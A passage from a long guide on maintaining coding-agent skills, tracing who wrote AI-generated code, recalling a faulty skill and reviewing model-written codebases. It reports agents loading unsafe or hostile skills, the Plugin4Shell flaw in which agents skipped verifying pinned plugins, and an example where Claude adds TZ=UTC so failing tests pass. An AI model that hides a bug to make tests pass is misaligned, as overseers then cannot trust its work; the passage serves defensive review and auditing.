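SafeEvolve had the lowest rates of unsafe retrieval and harm, but it finished the fewest useful tasks. According to the paper's summary, SafeEvolve kept usefulness within 0.4 points, but this is true only of the tasks before the new session. Usefulness fell by 12.7 points in the new session.

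Each row covers 150 tasks. Harm occurred in 6 tasks with SafeEvolve and 7 with SecureClaw, but SecureClaw finished 29 more useful tasks. On these results, a team using OpenClaw would do better with SecureClaw, though the agent still loaded an unsafe skill in about a quarter of the tasks. It rarely acted on one, but another model might.

The version that considered only usefulness cut harm by more than half and completed the highest number of useful tasks of any version. This suggests that ordinary upkeep also removes some of the danger, which is encouraging for teams with no special tools. But nearly a third of its tasks still loaded an unsafe skill, so someone also has to check for safety.

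### How skills change in real projects

Nobody maintained the libraries in that experiment. Two studies of public GitHub repositories show how much maintenance real skills get. Both studies selected skills by their files, so they cover skills written by people and by agents.

*How Agent Skills Evolve* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) followed 84,200 skills through about 751,000 commits, up to April 2026. (This is not the Huang team that tested skills written from experience.) After they were created, 58.5% of the skills were edited fewer than five times, and only 4% were edited more than 20 times. Most of the skills edited more than 20 times came with scripts, documents or other files tied to a particular project.

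Edits also came in bursts. Among skills edited more than once, 83.1% of follow-up edits came within a week of the previous edit, and only 6.0% came after more than a month. Teams seem to adjust a skill while it is new and then leave it alone. The figures may understate this neglect, because a skill that nobody edited again has no next edit to count.

*From Registry to Repository* (Gao, Baltes and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern. Of 13,782 software skills that appeared to originate in the projects that used them, 60.8% were later updated, typically twice. Copied skills were updated even less often, and 53% never changed after a project adopted them.

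#### What people edit, and why

Huang and colleagues had a model label the changes to 5,628 of the most actively maintained skills. Its labels matched human labels on 82% to 91% of items, depending on the question. About half of the changes (50.4%) improved a skill that already worked, rather than fixing an error, keeping up with an outside change or preventing a future problem. The most common specific reason was filling a gap in the instructions, followed by improving the skill's knowledge and making the skill easier for an agent to find.

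The steps of the procedure accounted for 18.6% of changes, and background guidance for 14.7%. Steps for checking the result accounted for only 4.7%, and instructions for recovering from failure for 7.1%, partly because many skills lack these parts. Only 35.2% of all the skills had steps for checking the result, and 49.6% had instructions for recovering from failure.

This gap is worrying for self-written skills because an agent that follows a wrong step needs a check to notice the mistake. In the earlier example of the scanned object, a one-line check of whether the mass was physically plausible might have caught the error.

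Gao and colleagues are a little more positive about checks. They compared the first and last versions of 256 project skills and examined the initial edits to 188 copied ones. New checks, constraints and recommended practices were among the most common additions. But people almost never revised the instructions for dealing with the user or monitoring a running process, and they revised those for handling failures in only about 7% of the project skills. An agent's first-draft instructions on these subjects will probably still be in the skill a year later.

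#### More additions than removals

Additions outnumbered removals by 2.7 to 1 across all the skills Gao and colleagues examined. The ratio was 6.1 to 1 in projects' own skills but almost even in copied skills, because people cut whatever didn't suit their project.

This comparison can't show text that someone added and later deleted, and it leaves out the skills with the largest changes. Growth isn't always bad, since many skills start out incomplete. About a quarter of the project skills had also changed to keep up with renamed files or replaced tools, as they should.

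Adding an instruction to a skill often leaves the old one in place. Suppose a developer finds that a release-notes skill misses commits and adds a line at the end telling Claude to include everything since the last release. The command at the top still fetches only thirty commits, so the skill now contradicts itself, and Claude may fetch the rest in some sessions but not in others. Changing the command would have been a smaller and better edit.

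Simplifying a skill accounted for 13.1% of the changes that Huang and colleagues labelled. In one case, the maintainers of a research skill removed an update check that had been running after every task. Reorganising a skill was much rarer, at 2.4%.

#### Security fixes that scanners don't notice

Huang and colleagues also ran two scanners on skills before and after 876 commits meant to improve their security. Cisco's scanner reported fewer serious risks after 15.2% of the commits and more after 12.5%. Snyk's reported fewer after 10.8% and more after 7.3%. Each scanner reported the same number of serious risks before and after the remaining commits.

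The researchers conclude that what developers achieve differs from what they intend. That may be true, but the scanner results are weak evidence for it. In the benchmark described earlier, Snyk's scanner caught fewer than a third of hostile skills, and a scanner that misses a risk can't detect its removal. A team that fixes a security fault should therefore test the fix directly, for example by repeating the isolated run and confirming that the skill no longer makes the unwanted connection.

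### Do skills get worse with age?

In *From Anatomy to Smells*, Hong, Imani and Ahmed (2026) looked for quality defects in 238 skills from popular repositories. They collected 26 pieces of advice from 29 online guides on how to write skills, and counted each departure from the advice as a defect. The average skill had 10.5 defects, and only one skill had none.

The most common fault, found in 94% of skills, was that nothing discouraged the agent from finding reasons to skip a required step. In 77%, the agent had no way to ask a person for feedback, and 69% had no step for validating the output. Only one skill exceeded the recommended limit of 5,000 words.

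To see how defects change over time, Hong and colleagues ran their detector on every version of the 142 skills with more than one commit. They report that most kinds of defect became more common over 35 weeks. But the sample grew from one skill in the first week to all 142 in week 29, so the added skills could have raised the rates without any skill getting worse. The rates were flat in the last seven weeks, when the sample was complete. Defects also rarely disappeared in the histories of individual skills, so there is good evidence that people don't fix them but poor evidence that skills accumulate more.

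It is also unclear how much most of these defects matter. Hong and colleagues did not measure their effect on agents, and their detector makes a fair number of mistakes, scoring 0.78 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed defects and false alarms. In the earlier test of advice for skill writers, a conventional list of virtues such as clarity and good formatting slightly lowered agents' scores. A team with fifty skills would do better to add a validation step wherever a wrong result could go unnoticed than to try to fix five hundred defects.

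### A maintenance routine

These findings suggest a routine that doesn't depend on anyone remembering to tidy up. It starts with a short register, which for the online shop could look like this:

| Skill | Owner | Test again when | Retire when |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| `release-notes` | R. Osei | The release schedule or commit style changes | The release tool writes adequate notes itself |
| `test-shop` | L. Marsh | The database or test command changes | One standard command starts everything |
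| `verify` | T. Anand | The checkout or start-up process changes | A better check has replaced it |

A new model or a new version of the harness is a reason to retest every skill in the table, so the table doesn't need a column for these changes.

#### Give every skill an owner

A skill's owner should be a person who knows the job well enough to tell when the instructions are wrong. An agent can draft edits and run tests, but it shouldn't own a skill it wrote, for the same reason it shouldn't be the only judge of its own `/verify` recipe. If nobody is willing to own a skill, the team probably doesn't need it.

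Personal skills need an owner too, which in practice is the person whose folder they are in. That person can review them whenever the team reviews its shared ones.

#### Review every change

Small edits deserve the same attention as new skills, because an agent will follow the new line in every later session. The reviewer should read the whole skill, not only the changed lines, since this is the easiest way to notice a new instruction that contradicts an old one. Given how skills tend to grow, it is especially useful to ask what the edit makes unnecessary and how the agent will know if the new step has gone wrong.

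When an agent proposes an edit after a failed run, the reviewer also needs to know what failed, because the edit might hide a bug.

SafeEvolve's rule of deleting or narrowing before adding is a good default when the problem is an unsafe step. Claude Code users can also limit when a skill loads. The `paths` setting in the skill's frontmatter takes a list of file patterns, and Claude loads the skill automatically only when it is working on matching files. This keeps a faulty skill out of most unrelated tasks, though a person can still start it by name.

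#### Retest when the model or the code changes

The model can change without anyone on the team deciding to change it. On 9 November 2026, Anthropic made Claude Fable 5.2 the default Fable model in Claude Code. People on its Pro and Max plans who had chosen version 5.1 moved to the new one at once, while Team and Enterprise users moved when their organisation allowed it. The command `/model claude-fable-5-1` switches back, which gives a team time to compare the two versions on its saved tests.

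Changes to the code are harder to notice, because they happen every day and most don't affect any skill. If the register shows that `test-shop` depends on `docker compose` and `npm run migrate:test`, a pull request that touches either one should prompt the skill's owner to run it again. A simple script can remind owners by checking whether the files and commands that each skill mentions still exist. It won't find an instruction that still works but has become wrong, so the owner should also reread each skill every few months.

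According to Anthropic, Claude Code's `/doctor prompt-audit` command checks a user's skills, `CLAUDE.md` files and other configuration for outdated or conflicting instructions. It could plausibly catch the contradiction in the edited release-notes skill, but it would be less likely to flag `TZ=UTC`, which is neither outdated nor in conflict with anything. A related command, `/claude-api prompt-audit`, looks for instructions written for older models and proposes fixes as a diff.

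#### Retire what no longer helps

Anthropic added `/skill-doctor` to Claude Code in the week of 31 August 2026. It shows how much of the context each skill takes up and how often the skill is used. The general `/doctor` check-up also lists unused skills and how much context they take up, and asks for confirmation before changing anything.

These reports are a good place to start, but usage alone is a poor reason to keep or delete a skill. A skill for restoring the database from a backup may go unused for a year and then be more useful than all the others. `test-shop` would be near the top of the list because Claude runs the tests all day. A skill may also go unused because its description is bad, which a better description would fix.

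Better reasons to retire a skill are that the current model does just as well without it, that its facts are wrong and nobody has time to correct them, or that another skill now does the same job. If a skill has caused harm, the team should switch it off immediately and decide later whether to repair it.

Disabling a skill before deleting it is generally wise. When Mao and colleagues removed the safety retirement step from SafeEvolve, the share of useful tasks the agent finished in the new session rose from 40.7% to 60.7%, while harm rose only from 4.0% to 5.3%. Strict automatic retirement evidently removed many useful skills along with the unsafe ones. But without it, the agent retrieved unsafe skills twice as often, so leaving them all in place isn't a good solution either.

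Claude Code's `skillOverrides` setting has options between on and off. Setting a skill to `"user-invocable-only"` hides it from Claude but lets a person start it, which suits a suspect skill that people still occasionally need. Setting it to `"name-only"` keeps the name in Claude's list without the description, which saves space but still lets Claude use the skill. The `/skills` menu saves these choices in a local settings file, so a skill that one developer turns off may stay on for colleagues. A deny rule such as `Skill(test-shop)` in the project's shared settings stops Claude from invoking the skill in everyone's sessions.

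Before deleting the file, the owner should search for copies of the fault:

```sh
grep -rn 'TZ=UTC' .claude/skills CLAUDE.md package.json
```

The owner should also fix whatever led Claude to write the bad step. If the delivery-date bug is still there, two tests will fail the next time Claude runs them without `TZ=UTC`, and it may well find the same workaround and save it again. The code Claude wrote while the skill was in use also needs checking, which requires a record of which sessions loaded the skill.

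## Finding out who or what wrote a skill or a line of code

People usually find out who wrote a line of code with `git blame`, which shows the last commit that changed each line and who made that commit. For `test-shop`, it would probably show the developer who fixed the discount codes, even though Claude wrote the file and the developer may never have read it.

An auditor needs to know more than whose account made the commit. Provenance is the record of what produced a file, from which inputs, and who approved it. For `test-shop`, a full record would answer four questions:

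| Question | Answer for `test-shop` |
| :- | :- |
| Which model or person wrote the text? | Claude, at a developer's request |
| From what instructions and inputs? | A debugging session in which two date tests failed |
| Who approved it? | The colleague who reviewed the pull request |
| Is the file in use the file they approved? | Yes, if nobody has changed the folder since |

Finding out who wrote a line takes different evidence from judging whether the line is right. Knowing that Claude wrote `TZ=UTC` wouldn't help anyone judge the setting. Reading the session would help, because it shows two tests failing just before Claude added the line.

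### What a signature can show

Git lets people sign a commit with a private key. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed these exact files and that nobody has altered the commit since. This helps answer the last question in the table, but only if a reviewer approved the signed version.

A commit's signature doesn't show who wrote the files, what Claude was working from, or whether a developer read the result. If a developer's computer signs commits automatically, the commits Claude makes there carry the developer's signature too. A team can make signatures more informative by keeping a separate key for approvals where no agent can use it, but a reviewer could still miss the mistake in `test-shop` and sign it with that key.

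### Commit trailers

A commit trailer is a line at the end of a commit message, and Claude Code adds one by default to name Claude as a co-author:

```text
Charge postage by weight

Co-Authored-By: Claude Fable 5.2 <noreply@anthropic.com>
```

For sessions in the cloud or under remote control, Claude Code also adds a link to the session. The trailer applies to the whole commit, so it doesn't show which lines Claude wrote and which a person changed afterwards.

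Trailers are now common. *Agent or Human?* (Horikawa, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied commits from 1,226 established open-source repositories. In its monthly tests, the share of commits with Claude Code's trailer rose from 0.3% in mid-2025 to 10.8% in August 2026.

Trailers are also easy to lose. Claude Code users can change the trailer's text or turn it off, and Cursor, another coding tool, has a similar setting. Microsoft changed the default for Copilot's trailer in three consecutive releases of its Visual Studio Code editor. Codex commits had no trailer until early 2026, according to *Codex CLI Commit Attribution* (2026). When a team squashes a pull request into a single commit, any trailer that remains applies to everyone's changes.

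Projects also disagree about what a trailer should mean. Apache's *"Authored by" and "Co-authored" tags* advises naming the human as the author if they made the substantive creative choices, even if AI drafted parts of the code. Under that convention, a commit message that names only a person is no evidence that they worked without an agent.

Horikawa and colleagues suggest that projects require disclosure and automatically check for it before accepting a commit. This can catch forgotten trailers but can't detect false ones.

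### Git AI's notes

Git AI, an open-source extension to Git, records authorship line by line. After an agent edits a file or runs a shell command, Git AI compares the files with their previous state and marks the new lines as the agent's. It marks changes that a person makes between the agent's runs as human. When someone commits the work, it collects these marks in a Git note, which is text that Git attaches to a commit without altering it. Part of a note might look like this:

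```text
src/postage.ts
  session_1 1-8,10-21
  session_2 9,22-30
```

Here one session wrote most of the first 21 lines, and another wrote line 9 and the last nine lines. The note also gives each session's agent, model and human author, with a link to the full session. According to Git AI's *Changelog*, the tool now links each line to the action that produced it, such as a single edit. This is much more useful than a trailer for tracing a mistake to its source.

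Each note belongs to one commit, and many Git operations replace commits with new ones. Git AI copies the notes across when someone rebases, squashes or amends a commit, but lists `git mv`, which renames files, as a known gap. The changelog also describes failures that the developers have since fixed. Some squash merges dropped notes or credited the wrong author, and changes to Copilot, Codex and Cursor left some of their edits untracked without warning. In very busy repositories, some users' notes never reached the shared copy. An auditor looking at code from before these fixes can't assume its notes are complete.

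The notes may also be missing from the auditor's own copy of the repository. Git AI's *Agent Blame* promises that they travel with the code through clones, but an ordinary `git clone` leaves them behind. As con/serve's *Git AI* points out, notes travel only if someone has configured Git to send them. An auditor without the extension can fetch and read them with two commands:

```sh
git fetch origin refs/notes/ai:refs/notes/ai
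git log --show-notes=ai
```

A signature on the commit doesn't cover its note, so someone with write access could alter the note and leave the signature valid.

Git AI supports a dozen agents, including Claude Code, Codex and Copilot, and had about 2,900 stars on GitHub, according to Git AI's *Track AI Code all the way to production*. Stars are a weak measure of how many teams use it. In September 2026, Four Signals' *Same mission, bigger stage* reported that OpenAI had hired the founders, and the project is now part of OpenAI. Git AI's notes use an open format, so teams that use other companies' agents can still read their notes if the project's priorities change.

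### Agent Trace records

Cursor's *Agent Trace* (2026) proposes a common format for this information, which any tool could write or read. A record for the shop's postage code might be:

```json
{
  "version": "0.1",
  "id": "7d0c2f5e-3b1a-4c68-9e0f-2a5b8c417d93",
  "timestamp": "2026-11-12T10:42:00Z",
  "vcs": {
    "type": "git",
    "revision": "c3a91f0be27d4856a1904fd27c6be8350d9e142b"
  },
  "tool": { "name": "claude-code" },
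  "files": [{
    "path": "src/postage.ts",
    "conversations": [{
      "url": "https://traces.shop.example/sessions/381",
      "contributor": {
        "type": "ai",
        "model_id": "anthropic/claude-fable-5-2"
      },
      "ranges": [{
        "start_line": 12,
        "end_line": 19,
        "content_hash": "murmur3:5c07e1d4"
      }]
    }]
  }],
  "metadata": {
    "example.shop": { "skills": ["parcel-weights@b81f3e6"] }
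  }
}
```

The `vcs` field identifies the commit, and `ranges` gives the lines that came from the session at `url`. A contributor can be `human`, `ai`, `mixed` or `unknown`. To trace a line, an auditor uses `git blame` to find the commit that last changed it, then looks up the record for that commit and file.

The `content_hash` is a short value calculated from the lines, so a tool can recognise those lines after someone moves them. The specification's examples use murmur3, a fast hash that does not protect against deliberate tampering.

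Agent Trace has no field for the skills an agent had loaded. Tools can put their own data under `metadata`, though, and the last entry in the example records a skill and its version there. Someone would have to build support for recording skills this way.

The format is still a request for comments, at version 0.1.0, and does not yet settle where to store records or how to handle rebases. The specification's sample record would fail the specification's own rules, because it gives the version as `0.1.0` and the rules allow only two numbers. In April 2026 the consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) rated Agent Trace as something for teams to assess and noted early support from the agents Cline and OpenCode and from Git AI.

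### Session transcripts

Git AI's notes and Agent Trace records both link to the session transcript, which is the best evidence of an agent's instructions and inputs. The transcript contains the user's requests, the agent's actions and their results, and it should also contain the text of any skill the agent invoked.

If the agent ran a bundled script without reading it, the transcript has the command and the output but not the code. To find out what the script did, an auditor needs the version of the skill folder that existed when the script ran.

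Claude Code and other agents save transcripts as they work, but a transcript stored only on a laptop can be lost with it, and an agent's harness may delete old ones. Git AI can collect these transcripts, including those of subagents, the helper agents that a main agent starts. It keeps them outside the repository, either on the developer's machine or in a hosted store. On its hosted platform, only the person who created a session can read the raw transcript.

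Transcripts are kept private for good reason, since they can contain passwords, customer data or a developer's unguarded remarks. But an auditor may then have a link to the evidence without permission to open it. A team should decide in advance how long to keep transcripts and who can open them in an investigation.

### Content hashes and pinned versions

A content hash can show whether a file has changed since its approval. Git already calculates hashes for everything in a repository, including folders, and this command prints the one for a whole skill:

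```sh
git rev-parse HEAD:.claude/skills/test-shop
```

If the reviewer adds this hash to the approval record, anyone can rerun the command later and compare the results. A different hash means something in the folder has changed, even if only by a space. The command hashes only committed files, so the auditor should also run `git status` to check for uncommitted edits. If the folder contains a link to a file elsewhere, the hash covers the link but not the contents of that file.

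Plugin marketplaces pin a plugin by recording the hash of the commit that someone reviewed, so that users install exactly that version. On 17 September 2026, the security company AIR disclosed a flaw in how four coding agents handled pinning. According to AIR's *Plugin4Shell*, Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI requested the pinned version but never verified that they had received it. Someone who controlled a plugin's repository could therefore substitute different code while the plugin still appeared to be pinned to the reviewed commit.

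Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, called it a safety lock that never checked itself. The user didn't have to click anything, because Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. Anthropic and OpenAI had fixed their agents by the time of the disclosure, according to *When Your AI Coding Agent Becomes the Attack Vector* (Trent, 2026). Microsoft had not yet released a fix for Copilot, and Google retired Gemini CLI instead of repairing it. AIR sells protection against attacks like this, which may explain some of its dramatic language, but the fixes suggest the flaw was real.

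A team that relies on pins should update its agents and compare the installed files with the reviewed ones. The approval record for a plugin should therefore include file hashes as well as the version number.

### Half of public skill files are copies

A skill's origin is harder to trace when people copy it between projects. For *GitSkills*, Destefanis, Graziotin and colleagues (2026) collected 3,797,117 skill files from 282,200 public GitHub repositories in July 2026. Of these, 50.5% were exact copies of another file in the collection, leaving 1,877,981 with distinct contents.

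Skills have no central registry. Sites such as ClawHub publish many of them, but developers also copy skill folders from one repository to another. Copying a folder this way doesn't copy its commit history, so `git blame` in the new repository shows whoever committed the copy. There is also no list of people to warn if someone finds a fault in the original.

Destefanis and colleagues grouped the files by hash, which identifies exact copies. They compared only `SKILL.md`, so two skills in the same group may come with different scripts, and an auditor who finds a familiar `SKILL.md` still has to check the rest of the folder. A copy with one changed word has a different hash, so the true amount of copying is probably higher than half.

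Destefanis and colleagues leave the question of how many of these skills agents wrote to future research. Their dataset keeps the names of AI assistants that appear in commit trailers, so a researcher could count the skills that disclose an agent's help. That count would be a minimum, because trailers are easily lost.

### Guessing the author from the text

Without records, an auditor might try to identify an agent by its style. Software can do this well when it only has to choose between known agents. It is much worse at picking out agents' commits from among those of ordinary developers.

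Ghaleb (2026), in *Fingerprinting AI Coding Agents on GitHub*, trained a classifier on 33,580 pull requests from Codex, Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. The classifier identified which agent wrote a pull request with an F1 score of 97.2%. F1 combines precision, the share of pull requests attributed to an agent that it actually wrote, with recall, the share of an agent's pull requests that the classifier finds.

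That headline figure is an average weighted by the number of pull requests, and 65% of them came from Codex, which was easy to recognise. The score for Claude Code was only 67%, and the average is about 89% if all five agents count equally. Ghaleb suggests using the classifier to flag undisclosed AI work, but the data contained no pull requests by people, so the experiment couldn't show whether it would also flag human work.

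*AgenTag*, a follow-up by Ghaleb (2026), added 6,618 pull requests labelled as human and removed trailers, product names and other text in which agents identify themselves. The new system told the five agents apart with a weighted F1 of 0.96. In a sample with equal numbers of agent and human pull requests, it separated the two groups with an F1 of 0.89.

Nearly all the useful evidence came from how an agent described its changes. In a test with a more even mix of agents, a classifier given only the text of pull requests and commits scored 0.89, while one given only the code scored 0.59. Much of Claude Code's apparent style was text identifying it as the author. In another text-only test, the score for Claude Code fell from 0.72 to 0.45 when that text was removed.

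The "human" label was also unreliable. Of the 6,618 pull requests labeled human, 334 (5%) contained explicit signs of an agent's help, such as a trailer naming a tool.

#### Agent or human?

Horikawa and colleagues ran a more realistic test in October 2026. They removed the signatures from commits by five agents and tested whether classifiers could distinguish these commits from ordinary human ones, in repositories that were not in the classifiers' training data. Agents had written 5.9% of the commits.

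The best classifier had an AUC of 0.859, which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen agent commit higher than a randomly chosen human one. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5. But only 33.2% of the commits it flagged as agent-written were by agents, and it flagged 49.7% of the agents' commits.

In a project with 100,000 commits and the same share of agent work, agents would have written 5,900. The classifier would flag about 8,800 commits, about 2,900 by agents and 5,900 by people, and would miss another 3,000 by agents. Some of the apparent false alarms could be correct, because the study counts an agent's commit as human if it has no signature, but nobody can tell how many.

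The classifiers relied mostly on length. In a typical repository, the median Claude Code commit message had 73 words, and the median human message had 10. When Horikawa and colleagues compared Claude Code's commits with human ones of similar size, the AUC of their main classifier fell from 0.786 to 0.543, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. A developer who tells Claude to write short messages would remove most of the evidence. On a smaller sample, OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-6 Sol did only about as well as the main classifier after seeing 16 examples.

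#### Why it is easier to tell agents apart

Each agent is a single product with its own patterns. For example, 97% of the Copilot pull requests in Ghaleb's data begin with a commit called "Initial plan". People have no shared template, and some write long, orderly messages like Claude's. Human messages have also grown longer since 2020, which narrows the difference between them and agents' messages.

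A classifier that chooses among five agents also can't wrongly flag a person's work, because "human" isn't one of the options. Once it is, the rarity of agent-written commits matters, just as the rarity of malicious skills matters for scanners. If half of all commits came from agents, the classifier that was right 33% of the time would be right about 89% of the time, with no improvement in its ability. Part of the gap between the studies also comes from what they classified, since a pull request usually contains more text than a single commit.

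Classifiers can also fail on agents that were missing from their training data. When Horikawa and colleagues left out Claude Code, the classifier that had done best overall could barely distinguish Claude Code's commits from people's, with an AUC of 0.524.

These detectors can help a team decide which commits to read first, but a high score is poor evidence that a particular developer used an agent. They are even less suited to skills, because the researchers trained them on commits and pull requests, not on the instructions in `SKILL.md` files. Git AI's developers reject detection entirely and instead have agents report what they wrote. The evidence supports their position on detection, although they have a product to promote.

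### Recalling a faulty skill

Suppose Claude writes a skill called `parcel-weights` for the online shop, to help later sessions import product weights from a supplier. One instruction is to convert pounds to kilograms by multiplying by 2.2046, when the agent should divide. The mistake is stated as fact, like the wrong assumption about millimetres in the other skill. A 10-pound parcel is recorded as 22 kilograms instead of 4.5, and customers pay far too much for postage.

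Someone notices on 2 December. The auditor then has to find every commit that Claude made while the skill was loaded, including commits unrelated to importing weights, because a skill's text stays in the conversation and could affect whatever Claude writes next.

#### Find when the fault appeared

This command lists the commits that added or removed the wrong number:

```sh
git log --format='%h %ad %s' -S'2.2046' -- .claude/skills/parcel-weights
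```

The line entered the repository in a commit on 20 October. Claude could use the skill before that commit, so the search should begin with the session in which the line was written.

#### Find the sessions that loaded it

If the team keeps its transcripts in one folder, the auditor can search them for the faulty text:

```sh
grep -rlF '2.2046' transcripts/
```

This search finds sessions that invoked the skill and sessions in which Claude only opened the file. The folder has to include subagent transcripts, since a subagent may have loaded the skill. The auditor then opens each match to rule out sessions that contain the number for another reason.

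If the mistake were in a bundled script, the number might not appear in any transcript. The auditor would have to search for the command that ran the script instead.

#### Match the sessions to commits

Git AI's notes connect sessions to commits and lines. Because the tool also records which action produced each line, the auditor can exclude code that Claude wrote before it loaded the skill.

Without these notes, the transcripts may still be enough to trace a commit. When Claude makes a commit, Git prints a short form of its hash, which ends up in the transcript. Searching the transcripts for that hash fails if a person made the commit, or if someone later rebased or squashed it, which changes the hash.

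Suppose the repository has gained 240 commits since the fault appeared, and 16 of them came from sessions with the skill loaded. The auditor's results would depend on the records:

| Search | Commits to check | Affected commits among them |
| :- | :- | :- |
| Trailers naming any Claude model | 180 | 13 of 16 |
| Trailers naming Claude Fable 5.2 | 110 | 8 of 16 |
| Transcripts and Git AI's notes | 14 | 14 of 16 |

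Three of the affected commits have no trailer because the developer had turned trailers off. Searching the trailers for Fable 5.2 misses another five, which Claude Code made while it was still using Fable 5.1. The model's name doesn't reliably identify affected commits because the fault was in the skill. Either version could follow the skill's bad instruction, and most of what both versions wrote was unrelated to it.

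The transcripts and notes don't cover two commits from a laptop whose transcripts no longer exist. To find these, the auditor lists the commits with a missing note or transcript, then reads any that deal with weights or postage. The auditor records the others as unchecked, since without a transcript they can't rule out that Claude loaded the skill.

#### Follow the fault beyond those commits

Later sessions may have copied the wrong conversion from the shop's code without loading the skill, so the auditor should also search the current code for the number. Other repositories or developers' personal folders may also contain copies of the skill. Comparing hashes will find exact copies, and searching for the number will find some edited ones.

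Once the code is fixed, someone still has to recalculate the weights already in the shop's database and refund the customers who paid too much.

#### Make the next recall easier

Much of this work would be unnecessary if each commit had a record of the skills that Claude had loaded, with the hash of each skill's folder. A team could have a hook save this information and copy it into the `metadata` of an Agent Trace record, as in the earlier example. The team should test the hook with skills that a user starts by name and skills that Claude invokes itself, and check that the records survive a rebase. The auditor could then search for the hash of the faulty version and find the commits without opening anyone's transcripts.

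## Reviewing a codebase that is mostly model-written

The recall of `parcel-weights` started from a known fault, so the auditor had a number to search for. Most reviews start with less to go on, and the reviewer has to judge whether a large, mostly model-written codebase is fit to use without reading all of it.

### How much code models write

Companies' figures for the share of code written by models measure different things. In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said that AI generated more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed and accepted it. That figure excludes Google's existing code and may include lines that an editor completed while a person typed. In December 2025 Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, reported that Claude Code had written every line of the 259 pull requests he had merged in the previous thirty days, which added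 about 40,000 lines. His figure covers only his own work on the product. Both figures predate this year's models, so the share of model-written code is probably higher now.

Claude Code also runs on model-written code. It is built on Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026), by Bun's creator, describes how Claude translated Bun from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust. Claude Code has used the Rust version since June 2026. In support of this, Willison (2026) found the version number of a then-unreleased Bun release in his own copy of Claude Code.

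In public projects the share looks much smaller. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) studied 2,168 GitHub repositories that contained settings files for coding agents. Commits that named an agent as author or co-author made up 3.9% of all 2025 commits, and 9.4% in repositories created that year. These are undercounts, because the commit trailers that credit agents are easy to lose. The share of commits is also a poor measure of the share of lines, since one commit can change a single word or add a hundred thousand lines.

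### The arithmetic of reading

The usual source for how fast people can review code is Cohen's *Best Kept Secrets of Peer Code Review* (2006), which draws on about 2,500 reviews at Cisco. Cohen, whose company sells code review software, advises reading no more than 300 to 500 lines an hour and stopping after 60 to 90 minutes, because reviewers who go faster or longer find fewer defects.

At 400 lines an hour, with two sittings of 90 minutes, a careful reader gets through 1,200 lines a day. The table applies that rate to Cherny's month and to two large rewrites described below:

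| Code | Lines added | Time to write | One reader's working days |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| Cherny's pull requests | 40,000 | 30 days | 33 |
| GitHub's Copilot runtime | 800,000 | 14.5 weeks | 667 |
| Bun in Rust | 1,009,272 | 11 days | 841 |

Cherny's 30 days include about 21 working days, in which a full-time reviewer would read about 25,000 of the 40,000 lines. Reading the Bun port would take the same reviewer three to four years. At its fastest, Claude wrote about 1,300 lines of the port a minute, which is more than the reviewer would read in a day.

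The rate is a rough guide. It comes from people reading other people's code twenty years ago. A translation that follows the original line by line may be faster to read, but even at ten times the speed, Bun would take 84 working days.

Better tools do little to change this, because reviewers still have to read the code. GitHub rebuilt the part of its Copilot app that displays changes so that a reviewer can open and scroll through a pull request of a million lines (Gimeno, 2026, *Rendering huge pull requests in the GitHub Copilot app*).

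### How people review agents' pull requests

Reviewers accept most pull requests written by agents, but a somewhat smaller share than they accept from people. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe et al., 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code with 567 made by people. Maintainers merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the human ones. Of the Claude Code pull requests they merged, 54.9% needed no further changes.

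An acceptance rate measures how often reviewers accept changes, so it can't show whether they were right to. Hurried reviewers and excellent agents would both raise it. The human group may also contain undisclosed work by agents, and Ghaleb warns that such work can mislead studies of code quality and bug density.

People are also poor judges of how much time agents save them once checking is included. Hora and Robbes summarise a controlled experiment by Becker and colleagues (2025), in which sixteen developers worked on 246 tasks in large projects they knew. With AI tools, mainly Cursor, the developers believed they were 20% more productive, but their tasks took 19% longer. The tools date from early 2025 and today's are much better, so the slowdown may be gone. The developers' misjudgement is still a reason for a team to time its reviews instead of asking people how long they take.

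Two experiments tested whether people understand code written with AI, and their results differ. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 developers complete tasks with an unfamiliar Python library, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz afterwards, the group with the assistant scored 50% and the other group scored 67%. The quiz tested knowledge that someone would need to debug the code later.

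*Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025) found no such burden for the next developer. Its 151 participants were mostly professional developers. One group added a feature to a web application, some with an AI assistant and some without. A second group then extended that code without AI. They took about as long, and produced code of about the same quality, whether or not the code they inherited had been written with AI.

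The two results are compatible. Code written with AI may be no harder for someone new to it to work on, but the person who asked for it has learned less from the job and may know the code less well than an author usually would. A team can't assume that the developer named on a commit can explain it. Both experiments used assistants that help a person write, so the effect could be larger when an agent writes a whole pull request alone.

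### Why random sampling misses rare faults

If nobody can read all the code, reviewers can read a random sample instead. This works well for common faults. If 5% of functions are bad, a random sample of 100 will include at least one bad function more than 99% of the time.

Serious faults are usually rarer than that. Suppose a codebase has *N* functions, *K* of them are bad, and a reviewer reads *n* chosen at random. The chance of missing every bad one is

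P(miss all) = C(*N* − *K*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*) ≈ (1 − *n*/*N*)<sup>*K*</sup>

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* things from *a*. With 10 bad functions among 10,000, a reviewer who reads 500 has a chance of about 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 60%, of missing all ten. Solving for *n* gives the sample needed for a 95% chance of including at least one:

*n* ≈ *N*(1 − 0.05<sup>1/*K*</sup>) = 10,000 × (1 − 0.05<sup>0.1</sup>) ≈ 2,600

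The reviewer would have to read a quarter of the codebase to find one of ten faults, and 9,500 functions if only one were bad.

The formula also holds only if the reviewer recognises every bad function on sight. If the reviewer recognises only 60% of them, the sample has to grow to about 4,300. A clean result proves little, because even if the codebase had 58 bad functions, a random sample of 500 would miss all of them about one time in twenty.

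### Ranking code by what it could do

A reviewer does better by starting with the code where a fault would matter most. Three questions give a workable order. What happens if this code is wrong, and can anyone undo it? What can it do, such as move money, access customer records or delete files? And how different is it from code that has run for months without trouble?

For a week of changes to the online shop, the answers might be:

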